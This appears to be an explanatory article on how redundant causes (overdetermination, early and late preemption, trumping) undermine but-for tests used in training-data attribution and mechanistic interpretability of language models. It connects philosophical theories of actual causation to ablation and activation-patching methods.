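# Overdetermination and preemption in attributing model behavior to training data and internal components

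## How behavior is attributed to training data and to model components

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a model's behavior to its causes. For language models, researchers in training data attribution look for the training examples that led to the behavior, while those in mechanistic interpretability look for the components of the trained model that produce it. Both groups test a possible cause by removing or changing it and checking whether the behavior changes. Philosophers have long known that this test fails when more than one cause would have been enough on its own to produce the behavior.

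Suppose someone asks a language model where Marie Curie was born, and it answers "Warsaw". Ten documents in its training set state this fact, each in different words. Two of the model's attention heads (parts that copy information from one place in a text to another) each write "Warsaw" into the computation that produces the answer. The attribution problem is to determine which document and which head caused the answer.

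Suppose a model answers a question with "Warsaw", ten training documents state that fact, and two heads can each write the answer. Removing any one document and retraining the model doesn't change the answer, because the other nine are enough for it to learn the fact. Switching off either head alone doesn't change the answer either, because the other head still writes "Warsaw". If a cause is something whose removal changes the outcome, then none of the documents and neither head caused the answer. Yet a model trained on none of the ten documents would not know the answer, and the original model would not give it with both heads off.

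Causes are redundant when removing any single one may leave the outcome unchanged. Philosophers divide redundant causes into overdetermination, where several sufficient causes all operate, and preemption, where one cause prevents a backup cause from taking effect.

The case is invented, but both halves of it are plausible. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sentence about Curie to illustrate how a real corpus repeats one fact across dozens of articles. Yu and colleagues trained a model further on made-up facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one, and raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. The share of the right documents found by TRAK, an established attribution method, fell from about 90% to fewer than 10%. For EK-FAC, another established method, it fell from 70% to 45%. Yu and colleagues think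 much of the problem is in the scoring, because the methods average over every word of a document, including the many that have nothing to do with the fact. Repetition therefore makes these methods less accurate, though not necessarily for the reason in the Curie case.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. This language model has 12 layers, each made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The model still did the task well when the researchers disabled any one MLP layer other than the first, but it could not do the task at all when they disabled every MLP layer after the first. This may be overdetermination, but it is also possible that each layer contributes a little and the losses add up.

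### How training examples shape a model

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written $\theta$. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a training example $z$. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. For a batch $B$ of examples and a step size $\eta$:

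$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{z \in B} \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Training consists of a great many such steps. A single one is easy to share out among examples. As the textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derives, the step lowers the loss on some other text $q$ by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{z \in B} \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_t)$$

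Each example has its own term in the sum, and the term is large when training on the example would move the parameters in the same direction as training on $q$.

Over many training steps, the contributions of individual examples become hard to separate, because each gradient depends on the current parameters and therefore on all the earlier examples. Yu and colleagues use a formula to explain weak attribution signals that also shows how this happens. With the usual loss, the gradient for a token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the right token. Other things equal, a document's gradient is a fiftieth as large when $p$ is 0.99 as when $p$ is 0.5. So if the ten Curie documents come one after another, the early ones change the model most. If an early one is removed, the model sees a later one while $p$ is still low, and that document has a larger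 effect than it otherwise would have. The retrained model therefore ends up nearly the same.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that most interpretability work now uses. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then keeps a running sum at each position in the text. This sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At the end, the stream at a given position is simply

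$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum (\text{attention head outputs}) + \sum (\text{MLP outputs})$$

where $x_0$ is the vector the position started with. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

Attention heads move information between positions. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head working at the last word can copy "Mary" forward from earlier in the sentence. The heads in a layer (GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers) work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons and work on one position at a time. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes neurons as pattern detectors that each add a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron's pattern is present. Because heads and neurons both add to the same stream,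 *Weight Patching* (2026) treats them as interchangeable units of study. A "component" can be a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a connection between parts.

Layer normalization rescales the residual stream's vector to a standard size before each layer reads it and once more before the output. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations as a minor complication, which is reasonable for their purpose, but it can matter more when components are redundant. Suppose the stream held only what two heads had written, both in the same direction and each with length 4. The sum would have length 8, and removing one head would reduce it to 4, but rescaling would bring both vectors to the same size, so the rest of the model would receive the same input either way. Real streams contain much more than this, so rescaling offsets only part of the loss, but it can do so even when no other component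 compensates.

A matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities. Researchers often measure behavior by the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task that Wang and colleagues studied. Its right answer is "Mary" and its wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

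The logit difference is a steadier measure than the probability because each component adds its own amount to it, if layer normalization is ignored. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Some redundancy is an artifact of a coarse measure. In the Curie case, suppose each of the two heads adds 4 to the logit difference between "Warsaw" and "Paris", and everything else in the model subtracts 1. The difference is 7 with both heads on and 3 with one off, so the model answers "Warsaw" either way. The head's effect is therefore visible in the logit difference, which drops by 4, but not in the answer.

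Continuous measures of an effect can still miss redundant causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two neurons that both feed a third component whose response levels off. Either neuron alone brings that component close to its ceiling, so removing one barely changes any downstream measurement, however fine. Mueller also notes that researchers who start from a continuous measure usually keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold, which turns the result back into a yes or a no.

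### What each family of methods changes

For data, the question is what a model trained without this example would do. Write $D$ for the training set, $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training on it produces, and $B(q; \theta)$ for the measured behavior on an input $q$. The leave-one-out effect of an example $z$ is

$$B(q; \theta(D \setminus \{z\})) - B(q; \theta(D))$$

If $B$ is the logit difference in favor of "Warsaw", an example that supports the answer has a negative effect, since removing it lowers $B$. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls removing an example the gold-standard definition of its influence. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a training set of $n$ examples requires $n$ retrainings. This is infeasible for a large language model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues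 (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that even the exact quantity varies a good deal with the randomness of retraining and tends to miss the effects examples have as a group.

Most practical methods therefore estimate an example's effect. The best known, influence functions, estimate without retraining how a prediction would change if one training example were weighted very slightly more or less. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reweighting is a different intervention from leave-one-out, which removes the example entirely. On an image classifier simple enough to compute both effects exactly, the two interventions gave different rankings of the training examples, so a low score indicates only that the particular change measured has little effect.

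For components, the question is what this same model would do, on this same input, with one part changed. There is no retraining. The experimenter runs the model, overwrites one component's output partway through, and lets everything after it recompute. The survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, gives the standard measure, the indirect effect. In simplified notation, with $m$ for the metric, $x$ for the input, $a$ for the component's normal output and $a'$ for the replacement:

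$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid a) - m(x \mid \text{do}(a'))$$

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set by hand.

Ablation is the version in which the replacement is meant to take away what the component contributes. There are several ways to choose it:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.
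- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts. This removes what varies from text to text and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that a head could still signal "a name goes here" without signaling which name. An average can also be a value that never occurs: if two neurons' joint outputs always lie on a circle, their mean is the empty center.
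- Resampled ablation uses the output that the component had on some other input.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and the choice of inputs determines what information the experiment can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output, such as that of a single MLP layer, with the saved output. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to that for "Rome", compared with an unmodified Colosseum run, that layer carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The experimenter repeats this for every layer. Since both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, components that handle only those shared features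 behave alike in both runs, and patching them doesn't affect the comparison. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead locates where the model represents the prompt's language. The experimenter can also patch Colosseum activations into the Louvre run, and the direction makes a difference when components are redundant.

Researchers usually want a whole mechanism rather than a list of parts. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections hypothesized to carry out a task. To find out what a circuit does alone, Wang and colleagues ablate everything outside it and run what remains. Their circuit for the IOI task has 26 attention heads.

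### The but-for test

All of these methods apply the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Mueller traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973. The leave-one-out effect applies the test to a document's presence in the training set, ablation to a head's output, and patching to a component having one value rather than another. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes head ablation as showing what would happen without the head. These methods ordinarily test one candidate at a time and restore it before testing the next, so each document or head is tested with all the other candidates still in place.

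*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies the same test to pieces of information in a prompt, withholding one at a time and sampling the model's answer again. It defines influence measured this way as dependence and "not internal reliance", and counts information as non-influential if it supports an answer the model would give anyway. Mucsányi and colleagues describe how the same property can help find mislabeled training examples. An example that resembles many others has little influence even on the model's loss on that very example, because the others teach the same thing. A mislabeled example has high influence on its own loss because similar examples don't teach the same thing. A low score means that an example is replaceable, but it may still have affected the model.

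Neural networks seem ideal for the but-for test. In history or medicine, nobody can rerun the world with one event missing, and Mueller observes that many rival theories of causation are appealing because of this difficulty. A network, by contrast, has no hidden variables. Its computation graph fully describes how input becomes output, and experimenters can read or set any value in it and rerun it as often as needed. Training takes more compute to rerun, but experimenters can also repeat it with one document missing.

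This control removes doubt about what would have happened, but the Curie case never involved such doubt. The experimenter can turn off the first head and know for certain that the model still answers "Warsaw". Because the answer stays the same, the but-for test wrongly implies that the head was not a cause, and a more exact experiment would give the same result.

Experimental control lets researchers remove several candidates together, and removing both heads would settle the Curie case in one run. But the researchers have to know which two to remove. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than $10^{43}$ possible sets in all. The search is harder for the documents, because the set that matters has ten members, a training set may have millions, and testing each guess requires retraining the model.

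## Kinds of redundant causes

Switching off both heads in the Curie case would show that the model needs at least one of them, but not whether both were writing "Warsaw" in the original run, or whether only one was and the other would have started once the first was off. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, calls the case overdetermination if two redundant candidates have an equal claim to be causes, and preemption if one clearly brought about the effect and the other clearly did not. In preemption, the first is the preempting cause and the other is the backup. Some writers use "overdetermination" for both kinds of case, so readers need to check which sense is meant.

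### Overdetermination, joint causes and sums

Structural equations make the differences exact. Each variable stands for an event, with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, reads an equation as a set of claims about what would happen to the variable on the left for each setting of the variables on the right. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with the new value and recomputes everything that depends on it, as ablation does with a component of a network.

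Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. The rocks hit it at the same instant, and either would have shattered it. Let $ST$ stand for Suzy's throw, $BT$ for Billy's throw and $BS$ for the bottle shattering. With $\lor$ for "or", the structure is

$$BS = ST \lor BT$$

In this example of symmetric overdetermination, both children threw, so $BS = 1$. Setting only $ST$ or only $BT$ to 0 leaves $BS$ at 1 because the other variable is still 1. The bottle survives only if both are set to 0.

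Causes that each need the other are different. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, which burns down. If one match would have been enough, the equation has the same form as for the two rocks. If the fire from a single match would have died out, the equation uses $\land$, for "and":

$$FB = ML_1 \land ML_2$$

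Here $FB$ stands for the forest burning down and $ML_1$ and $ML_2$ for the two matches. Each match now passes the but-for test. The actual events are the same in both versions, so a record of what happened is not enough to determine whether the matches were redundant.

When the outcome is an amount, causes can also add up, as in $Y = aX_1 + bX_2$. Removing $X_1$ lowers $Y$ by $a$ whether or not $X_2$ is present, so testing one candidate at a time finds both causes and measures their effects correctly. Comparing the losses from removing each cause separately with the loss from removing both distinguishes the three arrangements. For additive causes, the separate losses sum to the joint loss. For the two rocks, each separate loss is 0, while the joint loss is 1. For two matches that are both needed, the separate losses and the joint loss are all 1.

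The same comparison would help decide whether the MLP layers of GPT-2 small are redundant or additive. Mueller expects that network components pushing toward the same effect will often be additive, in which case each could be discovered on its own.

### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

Hitchcock's example of early preemption is a poisoning. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin hadn't done it, Backup would have. With $\lnot$ for "not":

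$$A = 1, \qquad B = \lnot A, \qquad D = A \lor B$$

$A$ and $B$ stand for the poisonings by Assassin and Backup, and $D$ for Victim's death. Setting $A$ to 0 makes $B$ equal to 1, and Victim still dies ($D = 1$), so Assassin's act fails the but-for test. In the actual case $B$ is 0, since Backup poisons Victim only if Assassin does not. Mueller classifies the backup attention heads of GPT-2 small as preemption because they contribute more once other heads are turned off.

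Lewis considers early cases easy, because the backup drops out well before the effect and leaves some later event on which the effect does depend. In the coffee story, that event is Assassin's poison still being in the cup when Victim lifts it. Call it $P$, so that $P = A$ and $D = P \lor B$. By then Backup has seen the poisoning and left, so if the poison vanished from the cup at that moment, $P$ would be 0, $B$ would stay at 0 and Victim would live. The death depends on $P$, and $P$ depends on $A$, so two but-for tests in a row connect Assassin to the death even though a single test does not. Andreas and Günther's *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* gives an early version of the rock-throwing case, in which Suzy's rock knocks Billy's off course in mid-flight.

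In late preemption, nothing stops the backup until the effect has happened. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the air where the bottle used to be. Billy's aim was perfect, so without Suzy's throw his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Halpern and Pearl add a variable $SH$ for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and a variable $BH$ for Billy's rock hitting it while it is intact:

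$$SH = ST$$
$$BH = BT \land \lnot SH$$
$$BS = SH \lor BH$$

When both children throw, $SH$ is 1, $BH$ is 0 and $BS$ is 1. Setting $ST$ to 0 turns $SH$ to 0, which turns $BH$ to 1, and the bottle still shatters. The two-step argument that worked for the coffee fails here, because even if Suzy's rock missed after she had thrown it, Billy's would hit. No event between Suzy's throw and the shattering passes the but-for test.

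One could object that $SH$ and $BH$ put the verdict into the equations by hand, and that the shattering is what stops Billy's rock, not Suzy's hit. Halpern and Pearl answer with a version that leaves out whose rock it is. At each time $i$, the bottle is hit ($H_i$) if someone's throw is on target ($T_i$) and the bottle isn't already broken, and it is broken if it was broken before or has just been hit:

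$$H_i = T_i \land \lnot BS_{i-1}, \qquad BS_i = BS_{i-1} \lor H_i$$

If Suzy's throw comes at time 1 and Billy's at time 2, then $H_1$ is 1 and $H_2$ is 0. The same rule covers both children, and only the order of their throws makes Suzy's the cause and Billy's the backup.

Lewis used to think that all preemption worked by cutting off the backup in one of these ways. Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) changed his mind with a new kind of case. Schaffer imagines a law of nature under which the first spell cast on any day decides the enchantment at midnight. Two wizards who cast the same spell, one in the morning and one in the evening, would then be redundant, although the evening spell does nothing. In Lewis's more earthly example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They hear both orders, but in a conflict they would obey the major, so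 Lewis concludes that they advance because of the major. Let $M$ and $S$ be the two orders, each of which may be "advance", "retreat" or silence. The soldiers' response $R$ is then

$$R = \begin{cases} M & \text{if the major gives an order} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the only options are to order "advance" or stay silent, the case has the same "or" structure as $BS = ST \lor BT$. The major's priority matters only when the orders could differ.

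Researchers disagree about whether trumping is a separate kind of preemption. Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, model a similar story by adding a variable for the junior officer's "effective" order, which the senior officer's order blocks. Their equations then have exactly the same form as the late-preemption equations, with the effective order replacing $BH$. Lewis allowed that something in a soldier's brain might block the sergeant's order in this way, but he thought nobody knew whether it did. In a neural network, an experimenter can at least look for such a block. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, sees little reason to count trumping as preemption at all.

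### Two structures with one table of outcomes

The two throws have four possible settings. The table gives the outcome of each under late preemption and under overdetermination.

| Suzy throws ($ST$) | Billy throws ($BT$) | Suzy's rock hits ($SH$) | Billy's rock hits ($BH$) | Bottle shatters: late preemption | Bottle shatters: overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
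| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns match. Substituting the first two late-preemption equations into the third shows why:

$$BS = ST \lor (BT \land \lnot ST) = ST \lor BT$$

The middle columns apply only to late preemption. When the rocks land together, both hit the bottle, so the structures differ in the bottom row by whether Billy's rock reached an intact bottle. Early preemption also has the same table of outcomes once Backup's readiness to act is a separate variable.

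So a method cannot distinguish these structures if its only evidence is which sets of candidates lead to the outcome. More experiments of the same sort don't help, because the table already contains every combination. Suzy and Billy are also interchangeable in the table, so any rule that treats candidates alike and uses only the table must give them equal credit. That is wrong if Suzy's rock alone caused the outcome. Walkingshaw and Erwig argue more generally that changing a function's inputs and observing its output cannot identify causes, because functions with the same outputs can have different causal structures.

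Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of preemption must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. $BH$ is such a variable. In court, such a variable might be the side on which a bullet entered the victim, if the two suspects stood on opposite sides.

This argument has limits, because the table does distinguish redundant candidates from irrelevant ones and from candidates that are both needed. The table is also enough for someone who only wants to keep the bottle whole, since both throws must be stopped under either structure. Intermediate events become necessary to determine which candidate produced the outcome, but even then the table covers only whether each candidate is present or absent. Changing a candidate's content is a different experiment. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas the same change by the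 sergeant would have made no difference.

For components, an experimenter can observe the intermediate events, for example by checking whether the second Curie head wrote "Warsaw" in the original run or only after the first head was turned off. For training documents, the intermediate events are the training steps, which are lost unless someone saved the model's parameters during training. Even complete search methods need this information. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm, tested on systems of up to 15 variables, that finds every cause of an event under one formal definition, but the user must supply the structural equations.

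Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines the kinds of redundancy relative to whichever theory of causation one accepts:

- An overdetermining cause is one that the theory counts as a cause although it fails the but-for test.
- A putative cause is a candidate that would pass the but-for test if some of the recognized causes had different values, with some of the other variables possibly held at their actual values.
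- A preempted cause is a putative cause that the theory does not count as a cause.

If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw. Under Dyrkolbotn's definitions, a theory that counts Suzy's throw as a cause therefore makes Billy's a putative cause, and a preempted one if the theory also denies that it was an actual cause. Suzy's throw is an "overdetermining cause" because Dyrkolbotn uses that term for any cause that fails the but-for test, although Lewis would call her throw a preempting cause.

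Dyrkolbotn adds the principle that "preemption requires proof", meaning that a putative cause can be dismissed as preempted only if some variable, not itself a cause of the outcome, shows that something blocked it. In the late-preemption case, $BH = 0$ shows this. The principle seems a sensible default for attribution as well. If two heads are redundant and nobody has found anything that stopped either from contributing, the evidence gives no reason to credit only one.

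### Wide margins, delays and partial backups

Some redundant causes are neither sufficient nor blocked. In one of Dyrkolbotn's examples, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. Julie's dose was enough on its own. Jane's was neither sufficient nor necessary, but nothing stopped it from working. Dyrkolbotn counts Jane as a contributor, partly because the alternative requires a cutoff between doses that count and doses that don't. Most people would hesitate to call her a cause if she had given 1% of a lethal dose, or to excuse her if she had given 99%, but no particular percentage marks the change.

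If three people each give half a dose, any two of them would have been enough. No one person's contribution is sufficient or necessary. Overdetermination in the strict sense requires each cause to be sufficient alone, so this case doesn't qualify. It does fit a looser usage that Dyrkolbotn notes, in which distinct sets of causes would each have sufficed, since each of the three pairs is such a set. An election won by a wide margin works the same way. No single vote passes the but-for test, but any of the winning votes would pass it if enough of the others were removed.

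A language model's answer can have such a margin too. Suppose twelve heads each add 1 to the logit difference in favor of "Warsaw", and the rest of the model subtracts 4.5, leaving a difference of 7.5. Any five heads are enough for the right answer, no head is enough alone, and changing the answer requires removing eight. A search for pairs of redundant heads would find nothing, because removing any two leaves the answer unchanged. The logit difference itself, however, falls by 1 with each head removed, so a claim that components are redundant is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome.

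Delays raise the same issue. Halpern and Pearl discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain fell in April, electrical storms followed in May and June, and a forest burned in June. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May, so the rain passes the but-for test as a cause of the June fire but not as a cause of there being a fire at all. Bennett thought it absurd to say that delaying a fire by a month, or even a minute, causes it. In Halpern and Pearl's analysis, the rain caused the fire to occur in June instead of May but did not cause the fire itself.

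A backup can also be weaker than the cause it replaces. In these graded cases, redundancy reduces the cause's measured effect but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score, and when it is removed, a previously inactive component adds 8. Removing the first lowers the score by 2, while removing both lowers it by 10. The first component passes the but-for test, so a search for causes would find it, but its measured effect is a fifth of what it contributed.

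### Whether a finer description removes redundancy

These cases suggest that the whole problem of redundancy may arise only because people describe outcomes coarsely. The exact way the bottle shattered did depend on Suzy's throw. Without it, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle slightly later and into different pieces, because his rock had a different weight, speed and spin.

Lewis thinks this reply is plainly right about some cases. Everyone dies eventually, but the hanging of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly still caused his death, because without it he would have died a different death. He objects to using the reply everywhere, however. People ordinarily accept that the same event could have happened a little later or a little differently, so they can't insist that any small change would have made it a different event. Lewis avoids this problem by asking whether the exact time and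 manner of the effect depended on the cause, so he doesn't have to decide whether a slightly different shattering would have been a different event.

Even with that correction, his other objection still applies, because almost everything makes some small difference to how an event happens. If poison acts more slowly on a full stomach, the exact time of a victim's death depends on dinner as well as on the poison. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. If the event is described finely enough, Billy's throw counts as a cause again. Lewis answers that Suzy's throw usually makes a much larger difference than Billy's, so the distinction is one of degree, even though it looks yes-or-no.

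He therefore replaces the but-for test with what he calls influence. One event influences another if a substantial range of small changes to the first would have changed whether, when or how the second happened. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Influence also handles the case of the major and the sergeant, because the test includes what would have happened if either had given a different order, not just if either had stayed silent.

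This test fails, however, when a backup would produce exactly the same effect. Lewis discusses a case by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She reads Jones's brain, sees that he will do what she wants, and leaves him alone. Had she seen anything else, she would have taken control and produced exactly the same behavior. No change to Jones's initial brain state would have changed what he did, so that state has no influence on his behavior, however finely one describes the behavior. Lewis has to connect the two through an intermediate stage, after the neuroscientist has decided not to act.

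Some effects also lack the fine detail on which the reply depends. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, Joe planned to drink a cocktail from the bottle on Tuesday night but could not, because it was broken. Suzy's throw caused this, but without her throw he would have missed his drink at exactly the same time and in the same way. Paul and Hall's *Varieties of redundant causation* (2013), a chapter of their book *Causation: A User's Guide*, also finds that strategies based on sensitivity to detail fail in the hardest cases of late preemption. The reply still has defenders. Williamson (2019), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, finds Lewis's objections to extremely fine descriptions unpersuasive. Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, defends the objection about spurious causes and argues that such descriptions fail on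 late preemption anyway.

The reply ought to work best for neural networks, since their outputs are numbers that an experimenter can read to many decimal places. Mueller considers this objection and answers that the problem changes form but remains. Adding numbers to his example of two neurons that feed a component with a ceiling shows how. Suppose the component's response is $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, which rises from 0 to 1 as its input $u$ grows, and suppose $u$ is $-4$ plus 8 for each active neuron. The response is about 0.99999 with both neurons active, 0.982 with one and 0.018 with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the response by less than 0.02, while removing both lowers it by 0.98, so the two separate drops add up to under 4% of the joint drop. Influence doesn't help much here either, because small changes to either neuron hardly alter the response near the ceiling.

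The loss of 0.02 isn't zero, so in principle both neurons are detectable. But many unrelated components will also shift the response by about that much, just as dinner and the distant planet affect events slightly. Lewis could set small differences aside because Suzy's was usually larger than the rest. Here the two real causes also make only small differences, so a cutoff high enough to exclude the irrelevant components would exclude both neurons too.

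Mueller adds that a chain of strong effects need not produce a strong overall effect. One neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first barely affects the output because it also triggers something that cancels the second neuron's effect. He also argues that a faster search does not justify missing a few causes. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search that overlooks redundant components would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

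## How theories of causation handle redundant causes

When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle and Billy's arrives a moment later, the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause. Lewis repaired the test by applying it in steps. J. L. Mackie and Richard Wright asked instead whether a candidate belongs to a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it with some facts held fixed. These are all theories of actual causation, which concern the causes of a particular event, such as this bottle breaking, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

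### Chains of dependence

In Lewis's 1973 theory, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event causes another if a chain of actual events connects them, with each event depending on the one before. In the coffee case, such a chain leads from Assassin through the poison in the cup to the death, but none leads from Backup.

To find out what would have happened without an event, Lewis keeps the past as it was until just before the event. This excludes what he calls backtracking, such as reasoning that if the cup had held no poison, Assassin must not have poisoned it, and then Backup would have. Structural equations also exclude backtracking, because setting the poison variable $P$ to 0 leaves Assassin's variable $A$ at 1.

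Chains of dependence don't help with overdetermination. When the two rocks land together, the shattering doesn't depend on any event in either rock's flight, so neither throw is a cause under Lewis's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis didn't count this against his theory, because he thought people have no clear judgment about such cases. He couldn't give that answer for late preemption, because people do judge clearly that Suzy broke the bottle, and there is again no chain of dependence from her throw to the shattering.

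In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed a repair called quasi-dependence. Suppose Suzy throws in exactly the same way but Billy isn't there. The shattering then depends on her throw, and the process connecting the two is the same as in the original case. Lewis suggested that this similarity is enough to make her throw a cause in the original case too. In the case of the major and the sergeant, however, quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause of the advance if the order has the same effects inside each soldier whether or not the major also shouts.

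### The boulder and the hiker

A relation is transitive if, whenever X bears it to Y and Y bears it to Z, X also bears it to Z. The victim's death does not depend on Assassin's act, but it depends on an intermediate event that does. Lewis therefore needs causation to be transitive for Assassin's act to count as a cause of the death.

The philosopher Ned Hall devised a well-known counterexample. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Let $B$ stand for the boulder rolling, $D$ for ducking and $L$ for the hiker living:

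$$D = B, \qquad L = \lnot B \lor D$$

The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. Lewis's theory therefore implies that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, even though the hiker would not have been in danger without it.

In both the coffee and boulder cases, each link in the chain passes the but-for test, but the connection between the first and last events fails it. Most people judge that the first event caused the last in the coffee case but not in the boulder case, so a theory that uses only these dependences can't match both judgments. Lewis accepted the counterintuitive conclusion that the boulder caused the hiker's survival. He argued that boulders generally kill hikers, and that people confuse this general tendency with what happened in the particular case.

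Other apparent failures of transitivity arise when two causal links involve different aspects of the same event, so they don't form a real chain. In an example by Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts made the flame purple instead of yellow, but the ignition depended only on there being a flame. The activation of a neural network component could also have several aspects, with an earlier component affecting one and the output depending on another.

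Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will usually not be transitive. He cites two conditions from Halpern that together would guarantee transitivity: the first variable can produce every value of the middle one, and every path from the first to the last runs through the middle one. A single neuron or head seldom meets either condition, since many others feed the same target and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream could be such a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret.

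As a result, researchers who look for circuits can miss the steps that produce an important component if they keep only components that change the final output. Mueller examined a published circuit for how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. It contained a feature (an interpretable pattern in the model's activations) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained where this feature came from. When he repeated the search with that feature as the target, he found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, then to increasing lists. Keeping every local dependence of this kind would make the circuit too large to understand, so he recommends keeping only some.

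### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

In Mackie's 1965 theory, whether a factor is a cause depends on its role in a set of conditions that together are enough for the effect, rather than on what would have happened without it. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit was not enough alone, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby, and it was not necessary for a fire, because a candle could have started one. But the short circuit and the other conditions were enough together, and the other conditions would not have been enough without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For the factor to be the cause on a given occasion, he also required the other conditions in its set to be present and every sufficient set without it to be absent.

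Under this last requirement, overdetermining events don't count as causes. When both rocks hit together, each throw belongs to a sufficient set, but a second sufficient set without that throw is also present, so neither throw is the cause.

The result for late preemption depends on what "sufficient" means. Billy's aim was perfect, so once he had thrown, the bottle was certain to break, whether or not his rock was the one that broke it. If that makes his throw sufficient, both his throw and Suzy's count as causes. If his set of conditions must also include the bottle being intact when his rock arrives, the set was incomplete because Suzy's rock had already broken the bottle, and only her throw counts as a cause.

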